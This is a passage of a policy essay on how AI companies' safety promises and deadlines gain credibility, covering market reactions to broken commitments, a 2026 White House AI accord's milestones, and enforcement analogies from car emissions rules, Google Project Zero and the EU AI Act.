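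In all three failures that reached the news, the company had admitted missing its target. Shares in two of the companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did 5.8 and 4.2 percent worse than expected over about two weeks around the articles, and both companies then received environmental proposals from shareholders. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the study warns that the public may punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it. That would give companies a reason to stay silent, the opposite of the advice that follows from the warning model.

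AI companies are easier to watch because there are few of them and several groups track their promises. The Midas Project noticed when xAI missed its deadline for a safety framework, and newspapers widely covered Anthropic's change of policy. But outsiders only learned how little computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team had received because insiders talked. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than OpenAI for taking safety less seriously in the first place. Anthropic, like Kraft Heinz and FedEx, made a promise and then openly withdrew it, which gave critics the most to quote.

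### Why investors punish late products

Investors react when a company misses a date that affects its sales. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that announced delays to new products. The announcements lowered the companies' market value by an average of 5.25 percent, or about $119 million each in 1991 dollars.

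A fall in the share price after a delay could reflect lost profits alone, even if investors trusted the company's next date as much as before. A late product earns less money, and rivals may reach customers first. In a later study of 450 companies, *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance*, delays were followed by significantly lower profitability over a three-year period around the announcement.

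The contrast with the climate targets suggests that investors care less about whether a company keeps its word than about how much money it will lose by missing a deadline. A late safety report costs an AI company almost nothing in sales, so its share price is unlikely to fall unless the delay brings a fine, a lawsuit or a blocked release. A delayed model should hurt the share price more, as a delayed product does. Yet Anthropic's shares rose when it paused its releases, perhaps because investors thought the pause made an accident or a harsh new law less likely. They may also have been reacting to other news, and one day's trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

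Share prices are a poor measure of credibility in AI safety because the people whose trust matters most, such as lawmakers, prospective employees and outside researchers, may change their minds about a company without trading its shares.

### Does one broken promise lower trust in other companies?

Whether a missed deadline damages a company's credibility depends on why the company missed it. Suppose outsiders can't tell whether competition in the AI industry is mild or severe and consider both equally likely. Each company keeps a demanding safety promise 80 percent of the time if competition is mild and 20 percent of the time if it is severe. Before seeing any company keep or break its promise, outsiders should expect a 50 percent chance that a company will keep it.

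If one company now breaks its promise, outsiders put the chance of severe competition at 80 percent, and the chance that the next company keeps its promise falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. It falls even though the next company has done nothing, because outsiders have learned about the conditions it faces. If the first company had broken its promise because of a dishonest manager, outsiders would have had little reason to think worse of the other companies.

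Kaplan's defence therefore protects Anthropic's character but makes the industry's promises less credible. If competition forced a company with an unusually strong reputation for safety to drop its commitment, it will probably force others to do the same. The defence also casts doubt on any future promise by Anthropic that would put it at a disadvantage while rivals carry on.

Mowshowitz reports that some people now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless, and he thinks the change has made it harder for companies and governments to coordinate. Williams and Freund fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own without offering more openness in return. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 review found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause,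 which is consistent with that fear. But the review doesn't show that they were following Anthropic, because all four companies faced the same competition and the other three might have weakened their pledges anyway.

The climate study offers weak evidence of a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set their targets later tended to perform worse environmentally. They suggest that these companies had seen others escape punishment and made promises they may not have intended to keep. A simpler explanation is that the greenest companies set targets first. Either way, broken promises did not deter large companies from making new ones. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

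None of this measures trust directly. That would require surveying the same lawmakers, researchers or customers about a company and its rivals, before and after the company broke a commitment. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety.

Karnofsky considered that regulators might read Anthropic's change as evidence that companies' statements about what would make AI safe are just talk, and ignore them. Or they might conclude that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation, and that leaving it to them is a mistake. He thinks both readings are mostly true. A lawmaker who took the second one seriously would worry more about who could enforce the next promise than about whether it was sincere.

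## Do deadlines work better when someone else enforces them?

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 without setting any dates. The White House announced dates on 3 December but specified no penalty for missing one. Deadlines in other fields have carried consequences. Some led to quick repairs, and others to years of postponement.

### What the companies signed

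National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out the four layers of protection described in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor. An independent board committee should oversee the auditors' reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

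It's debatable how much the companies promised. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, a former official who negotiated national-security agreements with private companies pointed out that the accord says "we believe each company should" take these steps. A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", the official wrote, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The official found "will" only in the promise to meet regularly about standards.

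But the accord also says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that never hired an auditor would therefore have broken its word, but until December it could have said that it just hadn't hired one yet.

### The dates set on 3 December

The White House used firmer language for some of the new milestones than for others. The table combines the White House's statement, as CNA quoted it, with an item from The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

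| Milestone | Date | Strength of the promise | What outsiders would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | Who is on the team and what it can do |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | The auditor's name and confirmation |
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | The announcement |
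| Draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | 31 December 2026 | Reported as a requirement, without a direct quotation | The roadmaps |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" | The standards and evidence that staff follow them |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" | A record of the meeting |

News reports blurred these differences. The News International wrote that companies "must" do several of these things, while *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applied "will aim" to all of them. A company that has no auditor by New Year's Day will have broken an agreement, while one whose board committee doesn't meet until February will have missed an aim.

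The board meeting has the softest wording, although holding one is among the easier tasks on the list. Perhaps the company representatives at the White House didn't want to make promises for their independent directors.

The companies got 28 days for the December milestones, with Christmas in between, and 59 days for those in January. But they had known since September that they were supposed to find an auditor, which gave them 93 days in all to do that. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that every signatory already runs the kinds of controls in the accord. If so, the deadlines are loose. That seems more likely for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Nvidia, whose safety framework contained only five of the nine elements METR looked for.

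All the deadlines are for hiring people, holding meetings or writing things down. Faisal notes that the companies have no deadline for completing an audit or for putting the safeguards fully into practice. The White House hasn't defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, and the accord doesn't specify what an auditor must test. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before its auditor has examined any models.

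In the original September accord, the companies named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor. The December roadmaps, as reported, cover only the first two. The companies may deal with chemical threats elsewhere, but they have no separate deadline for doing so.

### Who could hold the companies to these dates?

The accord contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it involved a lot of "self-policing".

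The former official compares the auditor milestone with the agreements negotiated by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The milestone would be easy to verify if each company named its auditor. But nobody could enforce it, and whether it would be effective depends on what the auditor gets to see.

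The government could still embarrass a company that is late. Its AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day working period (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last milestone. The task force has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). It could use the report to list which companies met their dates, though it hasn't promised to.

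One of the task force's four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take companies to court for deceiving the public. A company would be taking a legal risk if it falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but might not be if it openly admitted it was late. The FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but AI Central reports that Ferguson has described their safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, so he may be reluctant to make them do more on safety.

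The companies could also pressure each other. They have agreed to meet regularly, and Faisal reports that they will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A company that has paid for a thorough audit has a reason to complain if a rival hires a friendly consultant. However, Crowell & Moring warn that setting standards together may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development. If rivals tried to punish a late company by refusing to do business with it, they would probably make the antitrust problem worse.

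Trump has more control over deadlines inside the government than over those for companies, because he can replace an agency head who ignores a deadline but not the head of a company like Google. His executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* gave the federal budget office 30 days to look for grant money for using AI to find software flaws, and the personnel office 60 days to expand cybersecurity hiring.

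Congress could pass a law with penalties. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes many of them. If several companies miss dates this easy, the bill's supporters will have a good argument for passing it. If all six meet them, opponents can say the voluntary approach works, even though meeting them would show only that the companies can hire auditors and write documents.

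### How much pressure does a penalty create?

An enforcer makes a team work harder only if the work changes what happens to the team. Let Δ be how much extra effort raises the chance of meeting a deadline. Let *d* be the chance that someone notices a miss, *a* the chance that the enforcer then acts, and *F* the size of the penalty. If nobody penalises a company that meets its deadline, extra effort reduces the expected penalty by

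Δ × *d* × *a* × *F*.

Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one can remove most of the pressure. In the 12-week example from "Why would a company set a deadline it may well miss?", extra effort raised the chance of success by 34 percentage points. Suppose the penalty is 100, outsiders notice 90 percent of misses, and the enforcer acts on one in ten of those it hears about. The extra effort then lowers the expected penalty by about 3. If the enforcer acted on every miss it heard about, the extra effort would lower it by about 31.

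An automatic penalty gives a company little reason to work faster toward an impossible deadline. With the six-week date in the same example, the extra effort would save the company only about 2, unless the penalty grew with the delay.

A larger penalty can also weaken a deadline if it makes the enforcer reluctant to impose it, as American regulators found with cars. If regulators multiply a fine by ten but become twenty times less likely to impose it, the expected fine falls by half.

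### The 1970 car standards

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut new cars' emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same amount a year later. The industry had no proven way to do this in mass-produced cars, and some people thought the deadlines were impossible. A company that sold cars without certification could be fined up to $10,000 for each one, more than most new cars cost.

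A penalty that large could have shut down a major carmaker, and the government was unlikely to let that happen. The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the standards by a year if companies had tried in good faith and the technology wasn't available. When the EPA refused in 1972, the carmakers sued, and in 1973 a federal appeals court told the agency to reconsider. The judges thought that wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one.

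The EPA then gave carmakers another year but set interim standards for 1975, with stricter ones in California. To meet them, carmakers fitted most of their new American cars that year with catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases.

Congress and the EPA postponed the full standards several more times. The hydrocarbon limit took effect with the 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit with the 1981 models, and Congress loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides. The industry met none of the original deadlines, but it probably adopted the converter years earlier than it would have without them. California was also setting its own limits, so the federal deadlines were only part of the cause.

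An enforcer who can only impose a ruinous penalty or grant an unconditional extension will usually grant the extension. The EPA instead set interim standards, which made the carmakers do the part that was already feasible. Similarly, if an AI company can't finish a monitor for all its systems by the promised date, a regulator could require it to cover the most dangerous systems by then and give it longer for the rest.

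### Google's 90-day rule

Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, avoids the problem of a hesitant enforcer by making the consequence nearly automatic. The team looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, and reports them privately to the software's maker, which normally has 90 days to release a fix. After that, Project Zero publishes the details whether or not a fix exists.

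The deadline applies whether or not the company agrees to it, and no court has to decide whether the company has a good excuse for missing it. Publishing the flaw embarrasses the company and tells attackers how to exploit it, so customers will want to know why the company hasn't fixed it. The company can also usually fix the flaw itself, because it owns the code and can move engineers to the problem.

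The rule can hurt people who had no part in the delay. In January 2015, Project Zero published a flaw in Microsoft's Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft had asked it to wait, and complained that the decision felt more like a "gotcha" than a matter of principle and could hurt customers. The next month, Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that have a fix on the way. This removed some pointless harm without letting companies put off the work indefinitely.

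A company can also rush out a patch that blocks one attack but leaves the underlying flaw. In 2020 Project Zero began waiting the full 90 days by default before publishing details of a flaw, even when a fix arrived early, partly to give companies time for more thorough repairs. Since 2021 it has usually waited 30 days after a timely fix, so that users can install it before attackers learn the details.

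Project Zero says software makers fix most of the flaws it reports within the deadline. We can't tell how many they would have fixed anyway, because Project Zero hasn't reported a similar group of flaws without a deadline. But software makers have a clear reason to hurry, and outsiders can see whether they were late.

An AI auditor could work under a similar rule. If it found a way to get dangerous help from a model, it could give the developer 90 days to fix the weakness and then disclose that it existed. It shouldn't publish working instructions for getting help with a biological weapon, and it wouldn't need to. In 2025 Project Zero began announcing the affected company, the product and the deadline soon after reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private.

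The rule would suit weaknesses that a developer can fix by retraining a classifier or closing off access. It would suit alignment research less well, because researchers may not know how to fix a problem even if they have much longer than 90 days.

### When the government is late

Public agencies also miss deadlines that lawmakers set. The EPA, for example, has missed many of Congress's deadlines for writing environmental rules. Under the Clean Air Act, citizens can sue the EPA for failing to carry out a required duty, and a judge can order it to act by a new date.

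But the judge can't write a technical rule about air pollution. If the EPA doesn't have enough scientists or evidence, a court order may only move its staff from one late rule to another. Lawsuits therefore get particular rules finished, but the people who sue have a lot of influence over which ones. The Food and Drug Administration faced a penalty and also had more capacity, because the fees it risked losing paid for extra reviewers.

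The European Union has had similar trouble with its AI Act. The law required a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots, to be ready by 2 May 2025. It came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it was meant to explain took effect. The companies' deadline stayed the same, so they had over two months less to study the final code.

The EU also postponed companies' deadlines for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Most of these duties were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in certain regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The technical standards for how to comply weren't ready in time.

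It would have been unfair to fine companies for not following standards that didn't exist. But the extension saved money for companies that had waited and did little to reward those that had prepared early. Companies may now reasonably expect another extension, and some will wait again. Lawmakers can limit the damage by postponing only the duties that depend on the missing standards.

### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

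Companies write their own safety frameworks, so stricter enforcement may lead them to promise less. Under California's Senate Bill 53, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own framework. That is a small sum for the largest AI companies, but a court case would also bring bad publicity and force them to answer questions.

Suppose Birch, the invented company, thinks it has a 50 percent chance of meeting its monitoring deadline. If it puts the deadline in its framework, it has the same chance of breaking the law, so its lawyers may tell it to choose a date a year later, replace "will" with "aims to", or move the goal to a separate document. xAI's framework already describes steps it "may utilize", and Anthropic calls its Roadmap goals non-binding.

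Legal penalties therefore work badly with aggressive deadlines that companies set themselves. A regulator could instead set a minimum that every developer must meet and let companies publish harder goals without legal risk. For example, the law might require a working monitor by December, while Birch aims for June and publicly explains any delay past that date.

The regulator would still need to know what each company could achieve. If it asks the companies, they have a reason to overstate how long the work will take. Carmakers had the same reason in the early 1970s, and the government struggled to tell how much of their pessimism was sincere. An auditor who has seen several companies' engineering plans could give a better estimate than any one company.

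### What separates the cases

An outside enforcer helps most when missing the deadline has a nearly automatic consequence, outsiders can check the result, and the people responsible can do the work. If the consequence isn't automatic, someone must also be willing to impose it.

| Deadline | Automatic consequence? | Checkable result? | Enforcer willing to act? | Within the promiser's power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
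| Project Zero's 90 days | Nearly | Mostly | Yes | Usually |
| 1970 car standards | No | Yes, by testing exhaust | Only partly | Uncertain when Congress set them |
| The EPA's own deadlines | No | Yes | If someone sues | Not always |
| EU high-risk AI duties | No | Partly | Lawmakers postponed them | Difficult without the standards |
| Accord: hire an auditor | No | Yes, if the company names one | Unknown | Yes, if a suitable auditor is free |
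| Accord: minimum standards | No | Only if someone outside sees them | Unknown | Yes |

These tasks differ too much for the table to show how much each feature matters. Software flaws are also smaller problems than air pollution, and companies might fix them faster under any system. Still, the car standards and the EU delays suggest that a legal deadline isn't enough when the enforcer is unwilling to apply the penalty or the necessary tools aren't ready.

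The accord's dates are feasible, but missing them has no automatic consequence. The White House could create one without a new law by announcing now that on 1 January it will publish a list of each company's auditor, with a blank beside any company that hasn't hired one. It could do the same on 1 February for the internal standards and the board meetings.

That would pressure companies to hire an auditor, though not necessarily a good one. California is setting up a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This could help rule out unqualified ones. The companies could also agree on a date for the first completed audit and let the auditor publish a summary, which they could edit only to remove details that would help an attacker. A company that failed the audit would then have met its deadline, and the public would know what it still had to fix.
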